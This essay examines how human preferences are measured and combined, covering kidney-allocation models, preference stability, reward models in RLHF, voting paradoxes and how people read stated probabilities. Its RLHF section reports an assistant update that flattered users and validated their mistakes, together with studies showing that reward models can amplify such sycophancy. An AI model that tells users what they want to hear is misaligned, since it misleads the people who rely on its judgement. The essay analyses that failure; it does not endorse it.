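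In simulations of five years of matching, the algorithm found a match for about 62% of patients with or without the scores. But with the scores, it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. When the team replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the results barely changed. The results depended on the ranking, so a narrow preference had much the same effect as an overwhelming one.

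A simple sum of weights describes these pooled answers fairly well. Heavy drinking, for example, multiplies a profile's score by between 0.10 and 0.16, whatever the patient's age or other health conditions. But the scores are averages over 289 people, and possibly none of them weighs patients this way. Later studies fitted a formula to each person separately, usually by giving each attribute a weight and adding up the results for each patient.

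### Choices that run in a circle

Some patterns of choice have no scores that fit. Suppose a person chooses 100 times between each pair of options A, B and C. She picks A over B 60 times, B over C 60 times and C over A 60 times. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores always make each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. A won 60 times against B and 40 times against C, for a total of 100 wins out of 200, and B and C also won 100 out of 200 each. All three therefore get the same score, and the formula predicts that she will pick each option in a pair 50% of the time.

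The formula does not capture the only pattern in her answers, and more answers of the same kind would not help. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) attributes this limit to the model having only n − 1 adjustable numbers for the n(n − 1)/2 pairs that n options form. Freedman's eight profiles form 28 pairs, so the model has seven adjustable numbers to fit all 28.

*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) shows how to detect the problem by splitting a set of answers into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. When the cyclic part dominates, the overall preferences also form a cycle. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) adds the cyclic part to the formula, which then fits the answers better. But a perfect cycle still contains no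 ranking, so a kidney exchange could not use it to choose among three patients.

Sensible rules can produce circular preferences. Suppose a member of a hospital committee gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longer if the waiting times differ by three years or more. If the difference is smaller, she chooses the patient who would gain more years of life.

| Patient | Years waiting | Years of life gained |
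|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 20 |
| Y | 4 | 15 |
| Z | 6 | 10 |

She chooses X over Y and Y over Z because the waiting times in each pair differ by only two years. But she chooses Z over X because Z has waited four years longer. The psychologist Amos Tversky described this kind of rule in 1969 and found that it led some people to make circular choices between gambles.

### Rules in place of weights

Some people report using such rules to decide who should get a kidney. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined sitting on a hospital committee and explained their choices for three pairs of patients. Seven dismissed small differences between patients. One of the seven ignored a two-year difference in waiting time and decided by years of life gained. Three pairs per person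 were too few to show whether anyone's rule would lead to a circle.

Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise weighted equal changes in an attribute unequally. One counted dependants only as "none" or "any", because losing a parent seemed terrible whether it happened to one child or two. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Some rules also linked attributes, so that dependants mattered only if they were young.

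In hard cases, some participants decided by a single attribute, while four gave each patient points. A points system is close to a weighted sum, and many participants said weights best described their method. But when the interviewer asked about the weights, they could say only which attributes mattered more.

A weighted sum can misrepresent a threshold. Suppose someone thinks that having any dependants is worth as much as six extra years of life, and that the number of dependants makes no difference. Zero, one, two and three dependants are then worth 0, 6, 6 and 6 years. The straight line that best fits these values rises by 1.8 years per dependant, so the formula gives too little credit for the first dependant and too much for each additional one.

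The formula then gives too little weight to having one child and too much to having more. The person chooses a parent of one who would gain 10 years over a childless patient who would gain 14 (10 + 6 = 16 against 14), but the formula scores the childless patient higher (14 against 11.8). The person also chooses a parent of one who would gain 13 years over a parent of three who would gain 10, but the formula scores the parent of three higher (15.4 against 14.8). Freedman and colleagues could not have seen such thresholds in their survey, because each attribute had only two values.

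In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) propose a two-step formula. The first step transforms each attribute using a rule learned from the person's answers, such as reducing the number of dependants to "none" or "any". The second combines the results, for example with the Bradley-Terry model. They report that, on kidney choices, their models predict people's answers at least as well as earlier models did, and that a person can read the rules. The first step works on one patient at a time, so it suits a rule like "none or any" better than one that ignores small differences between two patients.

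### What a single score requires

Bradley-Terry scores are a kind of utility function, which gives higher numbers to the options a person prefers. Such numbers can exist only if her preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options she prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Her preferences must also be transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. The circle above violates transitivity.

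When outcomes are uncertain, economists usually also assume independence, which means that if she prefers X to Y, she should prefer any gamble in which X is a possible outcome to the same gamble with Y in its place. Together with a technical condition that rules out infinite differences in value, this lets economists measure a gamble's worth by its average utility. But if she thinks two patients have equal claims to a kidney, independence implies that tossing a coin to choose between them is no better than giving the kidney to one of them outright, whereas many people would find the coin toss fairer.

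The small-improvement argument, defended by the philosopher Ruth Chang, challenges completeness. Suppose the committee member cannot choose between a young father and a nurse who has waited seven years. If their claims were exactly equal, one more month of life for the father would decide it in his favour. If the committee member still can't choose, the claims were not equal, although neither was stronger. Two numbers can't express this relation, because either they are equal or one is higher.

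Philosophers disagree about whether such cases exist. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) gives the example of two possible lives that remain hard to rank even if the salary in one rises by $1,000. It argues that every outcome is better than, worse than or equal to every other, because incomparability has unacceptable implications for choices between lotteries. Even if that is right, the committee member may not know which claim is stronger, and a survey that makes her choose will record a preference she doesn't have.

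Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference from internal conflict, which look the same in such a survey. Someone choosing whether a runaway trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag is indifferent, while someone choosing between her mother and a thousand strangers is in conflict because two of her priorities strongly favour different options. If both people choose each option half the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives the two options equal scores in both cases. But the indifferent person presumably doesn't mind how a machine decides, while the conflicted person may not want it to decide at all.

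In simulations, some artificial respondents dealt with indecision in ways that didn't match the learning program's assumptions, such as always favouring one side. This made the program much less accurate by some measures and slightly less by others. When respondents could answer that they were undecided, the program needed considerably fewer questions to learn their preferences. Real people might use that answer differently, for instance to avoid the distress of a hard choice.

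Flanigan and Si also describe priorities that concern the whole set of decisions. Someone who wants kidneys shared fairly among social groups can't say who should get a particular kidney without knowing who got the others. Flanigan and Si prove that asking a person to choose within one pair at a time cannot reveal the strongest priorities of this kind, however many pairs the person judges. The Bradley-Terry model corresponds to the special case in which no priority depends on other decisions and indecision is only noise.

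Preferences can also depend on how someone asks. In experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began around 1970, people often chose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, yet set a higher price on the second bet. A formula would reproduce one ranking if the researcher asked people to choose and the opposite ranking if the researcher asked for prices. In their interview study, Keswani and colleagues suggest a similar check for kidney allocation. People would choose between two patients, and would also fill in a missing value, such as years of life gained, that made the two claims equal.

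Some preferences may form only while a person is answering. One participant said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter, but later, while considering a particular pair of patients, began to use working hours as a sign of quality of life. Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers who train AI systems on human judgements seldom ask whether a preference existed before they tried to measure it.

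### The same question ten times

A person with a settled view should give the same answer to the same question a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by showing people 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs recurred in every session, with the order of the patients and attributes shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. Fifty-two people gave enough answers to be included in the main study.

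The team had chosen three of the six recurring pairs to be easy, and on these people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three hard pairs, they did so 86 to 88% of the time. In one hard pair, patient A had waited longer and had an elderly dependant, but patient B would gain 20 years of life, compared with 10 for A. For that pair, 53% of answers favoured A. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

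Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. On that hard pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a Bradley-Terry formula to each person's answers, and found that people changed their minds more often when their own formula gave the two patients similar scores. This makes fitting harder, because the close cases that are most informative about how a person trades one attribute against another also get the least reliable answers.

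The team then trained a separate model on each session's answers and checked how often two models chose the same patient across all possible pairs of patients. Models from different sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, hardly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. Models of a simulated person who followed one fixed rule agreed on 88.6%. Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

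Both comparisons are slightly unfair to the participants. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, so they had more data and less random error than models of a single session. This probably makes the gap between 79.6% and 73.4% look too small. The artificial person never made a slip, but someone with completely stable weights who sometimes slipped in close cases would also score below 88.6%. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone's weights changed.

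*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, 6 to 20% of answers to a recurring pair went against the person's usual choice, and the share was higher when more attributes conflicted. People may be steadier about general aims than about particular patients. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92% of 530 people agreed with what they had written roughly 22 months earlier about how an AI system should behave. But they saw their old answer before judging it, which makes it easy to agree.

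### Whether the formula improves on the person

A good reply to all this is that a formula may be better than the person it copies. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed studies in which simple weighted sums predicted outcomes better than experts did, even when the weights came from the experts' own past judgements. A formula applies the same weights every time, whereas a tired or distracted person may not. If a committee member's answers differ only because of noise, averaging them removes the noise and keeps her view.

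Taking the majority of a person's repeated answers can recover her settled view more reliably than a single answer, but only under certain conditions. Suppose she states her settled view about a pair of patients 80% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to each other. The majority of five answers then matches that view 94% of the time. But if something such as tiredness pushes her the same way on every occasion, so that she states her settled view only 40% of the time, the majority of five matches it only 32% of the time, less often than a single answer does.

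Her view must also be settled. In the larger survey, people changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult. Keswani and colleagues say this shows that the changes are not just random noise, but noise would produce the same pattern. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts more changes when scores are close, because a small error is then enough to reverse the choice.

Changes over time are a stronger reason to doubt that it is all noise, since noise alone would not grow with time. Models from two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was only −0.12. Among the 153 people who were below the median for stability in both their answers and their fitted models, a model trained on one session predicted later answers worse as time went on in three out of four tests. For these people, averaging early and late answers may produce a compromise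 between two views they no longer hold.

Another 196 people in the survey relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on, which makes it hard to know which of their answers to keep. They may have been tired and taken a shortcut, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

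The formula must also be able to express the person's view. A weighted sum can't capture the "none or any" rule above, so it will make the same mistakes every time, however many of her answers it is fitted to. Its consistency is then a disadvantage, because a person who applied the rule herself with occasional slips would treat most patients as she intended.

These conditions are hard to check because nothing that happens after a transplant shows who should have had the kidney. The studies Dawes reviewed could compare both expert and formula with what later happened, and the colon cancer researchers could compare risk scores with survival. Predicting a person's next answer is a poor substitute, because a formula that corrects her slips will sometimes disagree with her. A better test would take the pairs on which she and the formula disagree, show her both choices on another day without saying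 which was hers, and ask her to choose after thinking it over. If she usually sided with the formula, that would be some evidence that it represents her judgement better than her first answers did.

The evidence for using a formula is strongest in clear cases. People gave their usual answer to Boerstler's easy pairs at least 99% of the time, and almost all agreed with each other, so a formula that reproduced those answers would copy a stable judgement. Many ties in a kidney exchange could also be clear cases, because options that allow the same number of transplants may involve patients with different claims to a kidney.

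In a hard pair, a committee member might choose patient A only 53% of the time, but a tie-breaking rule based on her scores would always give the kidney to patients like A over patients like B. She might prefer to toss a coin or discuss the case. An exchange could let the formula decide only when the scores are far apart and send close cases to a committee, though it would still have to choose the cut-off. This would probably suit most of the people interviewed, since 17 of the 20 wanted hospitals to use AI cautiously in these decisions and many asked for people to oversee it.

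## Chat assistants: one score from many people's comparisons

Companies that make chat assistants want them to be helpful, honest and harmless, but nobody knows how to write that aim as a quantity a computer can maximise. So the companies pay people, known as raters, to compare answers, and use a formula fitted to those comparisons in place of the aim. While a kidney exchange could fit its formula to the choices of a single committee member, a chat assistant's formula is fitted to the choices of many raters at once, and it affects the answers that millions of other people receive.

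### From comparisons to an assistant

A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. The company uses many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number, the answer's score. Training adjusts this network until the differences between its scores fit the raters' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. Freedman's team needed scores for only eight patient profiles, but a reward model has to score any text, including answers no rater has read.

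The company then trains the assistant to write answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from the original model's behaviour. The whole method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for its ideal result:

new probability of an answer = original probability × e^(β × score) / Z

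Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means a stronger push towards high scores.

### What a vote leaves out

Suppose 100 raters compare a short answer with a long one. Fifty-five mildly prefer the short answer because it saves them a minute, and 45 badly need the long one because only it explains a step they can't do alone. The difference in score that best fits these votes is ln(55/45), or about 0.20, in favour of the short answer, and it would be the same if the 45 had hardly cared.

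If the original model writes the two answers equally often, training with β at 1 gives an assistant that writes the short one 55% of the time. That share rises to 88% with β at 10 and 98% with β at 20, so a narrow majority of raters can decide which answer nearly every user gets.

To see what people could lose from this, suppose we could measure how much each person benefits from getting the answer they prefer. Here are two invented groups of 100 people.

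| | Benefit to each of the 55 from the short answer | Benefit to each of the 45 from the long answer | Average if everyone gets the short answer | Average if everyone gets the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.55 | 4.50 |

The short answer is better on average for group 1 and the long answer is much better for group 2, but both groups vote 55 to 45, so no method that uses only the votes can choose correctly for both. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss by dividing the best achievable average benefit by the average benefit that training delivers. For group 2, the ratio is 4.50 / 0.55, or about 8.

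Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if raters differ in ways the data doesn't record, even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which answers benefit people more on average. Their example is an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grants less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the few who needed to know about the grants.

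The ranking is still correct if people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer. Careless slips might follow such a pattern, but a minority's special need for one kind of answer does not. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that an assistant could be dangerous if it instead served whoever felt most strongly.

Some companies and researchers ask raters whether an answer is "slightly" or "much" better. This helps a little, but a rater may tick "much better" because a long answer annoys them or because they depend on one, and the recorded rating is the same in both cases.

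### How often raters agree

People often disagree about which answer is better. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons in which two paid crowd workers and two screened experts judged every pair of answers. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, including cases where only one of them called a tie. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers. These were probably the easier pairs, yet the experts chose one answer and the crowd workers the other in 9.2% of them.

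Other recent figures are higher. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between human raters approached 80% on 300 sampled prompts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890, which is close to perfect agreement. The way researchers prepare the data may partly explain such a high number. For an earlier dataset in the same series, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) kept the three most similar ratings of each pair and dropped pairs with widely spread ratings, which raised kappa to 0.843. Leaving out ties raised it further, to 0.878. A reward model trained on the filtered data is therefore not trained on the pairs people disagreed about most.

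Raters are also not always consistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same answers again after three days and chose the same side only 68% of the time. But inconsistency doesn't account for all the disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found clear disagreement on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and read a sample of these pairs to find the causes. The most common was length, which played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. For instance, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the sampled MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

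*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that the usual method assumes pooling raters' answers will recover one true signal behind their disagreement. For the necklace question there probably isn't one, because some people want a quick opinion and others want things to consider. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models fail to distinguish such matters of taste from clear cases. One model, which predicted scores on a five-point scale, gave two answers scores that differed on average by 1.57 points when raters agreed and by 1.34 when they strongly disagreed.

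So the choice of raters also matters, and averages can hide its effect. In Jha's study, the experts and the crowd workers ranked the six language models that wrote the answers in the same order. Jha calculates that with 20 models, switching rater groups would almost certainly have changed the order.

### A voting rule nobody chose

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training one score on many people's comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting method. In their version, an answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers.

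As explained in the kidney section, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores make each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If people compare every pair of answers equally often, an answer with a higher score always has more expected wins, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins. Here is an example with three answers to one question.

| | Preferred order |
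|---|---|
| 60 raters | short, medium, long |
| 40 raters | medium, long, short |

The short answer beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 0.60. The medium answer gets 40% of the votes against the short one and 100% against the long one, so its count is the average, 0.70. The long answer's count is 0.20. The reward model gives the medium answer the highest score, although most raters prefer the short one to it. This may be a good outcome, since nobody ranks the medium answer last. But it is a decision about whose wishes count, and An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers make this decision even when they mean to stay neutral on how to combine preferences.

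The winner also depends on which other answers the company includes. Without the long answer, the short one beats the medium one by 60 to 40, though no rater has changed their mind about either. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that problems of this kind are hard to escape. Suppose there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any order. Then no way of combining their rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

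- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order for two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single voter always gets their way.

The Borda count breaks the second condition. Arrow's theorem applies to reward models insofar as they combine many people's rankings into one. It doesn't cover methods that also use how strong preferences are, and it doesn't predict how often problems will arise. If people's preferences all follow a single scale, such as length, simple majority voting usually gives a consistent order.

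A Borda count also rewards tactical voting. If the 60 raters who like the short answer falsely rank the medium one last, its count falls from 0.70 to 0.40 and the short answer wins. Paid raters rarely have a reason to do this, but users giving feedback on a politically charged topic might.

The proof assumes that raters compare random pairs without limit and that the scores can take any values. Companies usually collect a few comparisons for each question and rely on the network to generalise from similar ones. The Borda result therefore describes what training pushes the scores towards, and a real reward model may also score answers by cues that no rater favoured. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of comparisons with opposite preferences tended to learn incidental patterns, such as the format of the text.

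### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, and began withdrawing it within four days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million.

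OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. This signal seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures.

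The decision to release the update was also a joint one. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had noticed something the company did not measure, since none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the test results and the users' response, and later said this was the wrong decision.

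A click on a thumb icon rates one answer rather than comparing two, and in this case the main signal had worked against flattery. To test whether ordinary reward models favour flattery, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score.

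The formula for RLHF shows how training can amplify such a gap. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections. With β at 1, the rate of agreement rises to

0.2 × 2.72 / (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8) = 0.40,

and with β at 3 it rises to 0.83. Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction by having a model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The more answers it had to choose from, the more often the winner agreed with the user's mistake on the questions where agreement scored higher, and the less often on the others. Better scores on average are therefore compatible with more flattery on a sizable minority of questions.

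Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Better-informed raters would help with the second problem but perhaps not the first. Either way, a user who asks an assistant to check a plan and is told the plan is good may think two judgements support it, when the assistant has only repeated the user's own.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They prove that the right amount produces the smallest change to the assistant that stops training from increasing sycophancy. But they did not test the method, which requires reliably detecting both the false belief and the answer's agreement with it.

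### Preferences as the wrong target

A more basic objection is that preferences are the wrong target, however well a company measures them. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, start from the idea that people build their preferences out of values and reasons. Preferences therefore change as people learn or their circumstances change, and some choices are too hard for a person to have any preference. In a narrow task such as planning a trip, people are usually willing to trade comfort against time, and a single score can capture that trade-off. A general assistant helps the same person with many different things over a long period, and Tan and colleagues argue that no fixed score can represent everything that person cares about.

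They also argue that a majority can want the wrong thing. Most users might say they would enjoy an assistant that produces copyrighted stories. Their votes are good evidence of that, but don't settle whether the assistant should produce the stories, since the copyright holders have a claim too. Likewise, if most raters fail to notice a certain kind of abuse, a reward model trained on their judgements of harm will fail to detect it too.

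Tan and colleagues suggest replacing preferences with norms that suit the system's role and that the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant would admit that it may not know what a person wants. It would help someone facing a hard choice to understand the options, without pretending that one is clearly best. It would refuse to help them harm others. An assistant that flattered its users would fail by this standard, even if every user enjoyed it.

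A company that aims at a norm still needs raters to judge whether an answer was respectful or an explanation adequate, and they will disagree about that too. Tan and colleagues point out that raters already make such judgments when a company asks them which answer is more harmless, so their proposal partly describes what companies do now. In practice, aiming at a norm lets a company conclude that most of its raters made a mistake, whereas the majority is right by definition if preferences are the target.

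### Scores that keep the disagreement

Supporters of preference models can answer that many of these faults come from the single score. One remedy is to train a reward model to give each answer an average score and a spread. The necklace answers might have similar averages and wide spreads, so the company could see that people disagree.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such models could distinguish pairs that divided raters from pairs on which they agreed. Their standard models had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A model that predicted both an average score and a spread reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted raters' choices as well as the standard models did. The gains are modest, and a company that relied on the spread would miss many questions that divide raters.

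A company also has to decide how to use the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of comparisons, with some raters choosing the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of these prompts. A model that produced a range of scores did so on 32% when the team used its average score. The figure fell to 13% when they used a score near the bottom of the range instead, because the harmful answers scored high for helpfulness but low for harmlessness. Using the low score gave 66% accuracy on ordinary questions, compared with 68% for the standard model.

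Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models and give each a weight. They aim for the total weight of the models that score an answer higher to match the share of raters who prefer it. In the example of the short and long answers, a model with a weight of 0.55 would score the short answer higher and one with a weight of 0.45 would score the long answer higher, which would match the raters exactly. A single model has to rank one answer first, so it is off by at least 0.45. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of models can come close to matching the raters in general, and in their experiments such sets had lower error than the best possible single model.

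These models don't correspond to real groups of people, because many different mixtures of raters would produce the same percentages. The company still has to give each user an answer. If it picks a model at random according to the weights, 45% of users get the long answer, whether or not they need it. Of the 45 users in every 100 who need it, only about 20 would get it. Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing several answers or letting users choose a model, which would suit this case better. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly notes that methods designed to respect diversity can still lose it if they finally select one acceptable answer over the others.

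### Written principles

Companies can also write down what they want and have people or other models judge answers against that text. Tan and colleagues regard constitutional AI, in which a model receives feedback based on a written list of principles, as a step towards their proposal. Shapira and colleagues think their results support this kind of feedback, because explicit rules need not reflect the raters' preference for agreement.

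Evidence from 2025 suggests that written criteria help but don't end disagreement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that writing out what each comparison should reward improved the labels from language models and helped keep conflicting preferences out of the training data. In *Omni-Reward*, a small group of doctoral students judged answers against a specific written criterion for each case. The team discarded 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too narrow, and another 15% because the students could not agree which answer met it. Agreement on the remaining samples was good, at 0.70 on a scale similar to kappa's.

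A principle also has no effect if nobody checks whether the model follows it. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its public Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and treat such problems as grounds for stopping the release.

The checks can also work against the principle. Companies often use language models as judges, and a natural principle is to ask users what they mean when a question is unclear. Zhang and colleagues had a language model score answers to unclear questions out of 10. Answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.9. The model would probably also have given a lower score to an assistant that asked whether its user wanted a short or long answer.

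## Rain forecasts and chatbot confidence: what people take a probability to mean

The next stage of a joint decision is to state how uncertain a judgement is. Two people can accept the same percentage while taking it as a share of different things, even though percentages seem well suited to this stage because they are precise and need no technical vocabulary.

### Three readings of a rain forecast

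For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities in autumn 2002 what that forecast means. People chose from three answers: it will rain for 30% of the time, in 30% of the region, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

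About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose "days", a quarter chose "time" and a few chose "region". In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, only a fifth to a third chose "days", and "time" was the most common answer. People in these four cities most often picked "days" as the worst of the three answers. Several people in New York and Berlin, when asked to explain the forecast in their own words, said it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Amsterdam thought the figure showed how much rain would fall.

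Someone who chooses "time" or "region" is certain it will rain and unsure only how long or where. Someone who chooses "days" thinks it will probably stay dry.

Gigerenzer and colleagues trace the confusion to a missing reference class, the set of cases that a percentage is a share of. The forecast mentions only one day, so listeners have to supply the set themselves. A psychiatrist caused the same confusion when he told patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30 to 50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters. He found this out only when he asked them.

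The shares in the survey probably depend on how the researchers worded the answers. When Allan Murphy and colleagues asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, a similar question for a study published in 1980, only 3% chose "time" and 3% chose "area". The other options in that study were longer and spelled out both possibilities, rain and no rain. "It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow" is an odd sentence, and some people who rejected it may still have understood that tomorrow might stay dry. Begley reports in *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* that the psychologist Susan Joslyn, who led a study of 450 college students, said about half of people know the intended meaning.

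The misreadings also made little difference to one everyday decision. Gigerenzer's team asked people at what chance of rain they would take an umbrella on an hour's walk. The average was 56% for those who had chosen "days", 54% for "time" and 51% for "region". People may have learned from experience which percentages usually come before a wet day, without working out what the figure refers to. The psychiatrist's patients had never taken the drug, so they had no such experience to draw on.

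### Calibration and usefulness

A reference class also lets people check forecasts. One wet day doesn't show that a 30% forecast was wrong, but 100 such forecasts can be compared with what happened. If it rained on about 30 of those days, the forecasts were calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matched how often it rained. If it rained on 50 of them, 30% was too low.

A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days in a town with two forecasters, Ana and Ben. Ana forecasts 30% every day, while Ben forecasts 10% on some days and 60% on others.

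| Forecaster | Forecast | Number of days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| Ben | 10% | 60 | 6 |
| Ben | 60% | 40 | 24 |

Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated. But someone who takes an umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 50% would never take one if they followed Ana's forecasts, and would get wet on 30 days. The same person would carry an umbrella on 40 days and get wet on only 6 if they followed Ben's. The AUC, the measure used for the colon cancer scores, shows how well forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. It is 0.79 for Ben and 0.5 for Ana, which is the same as guessing.

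The Brier score rewards both calibration and separation. It is the average of

(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Ana scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and the same calculation gives Ben 0.15.

### Words for probabilities

People often prefer to express uncertainty in words, which are even less precise than numbers. In March 1951, an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts behind the report, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, and the official had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their figures ranged from about 20% to 80%.

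Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned numbers to five phrases. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some analysts liked the table, but others laughed at it or objected that it gave language a false precision. Kent called these opponents "poets" but admitted they had one good argument, which was that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully the analysts wrote. He gave up trying to establish an agreed vocabulary.

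In a CIA comparison of analysts and policy officials, people agreed much more on the meaning of some probability phrases than others. For "unlikely", the most common answer in both groups was 20%, and about 80% of each group answered within ten percentage points of it. For "serious possibility", the most common answer was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy officials, and only about half of each group answered within ten points of their group's most common answer.

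The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research, gives readers a table defining its probability terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested how well the table works. They asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the intended probability. One group saw no definitions, another could open the table at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term in the sentence itself.

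| Term | IPCC definition | Median estimate without numbers in the sentence | Median estimate with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

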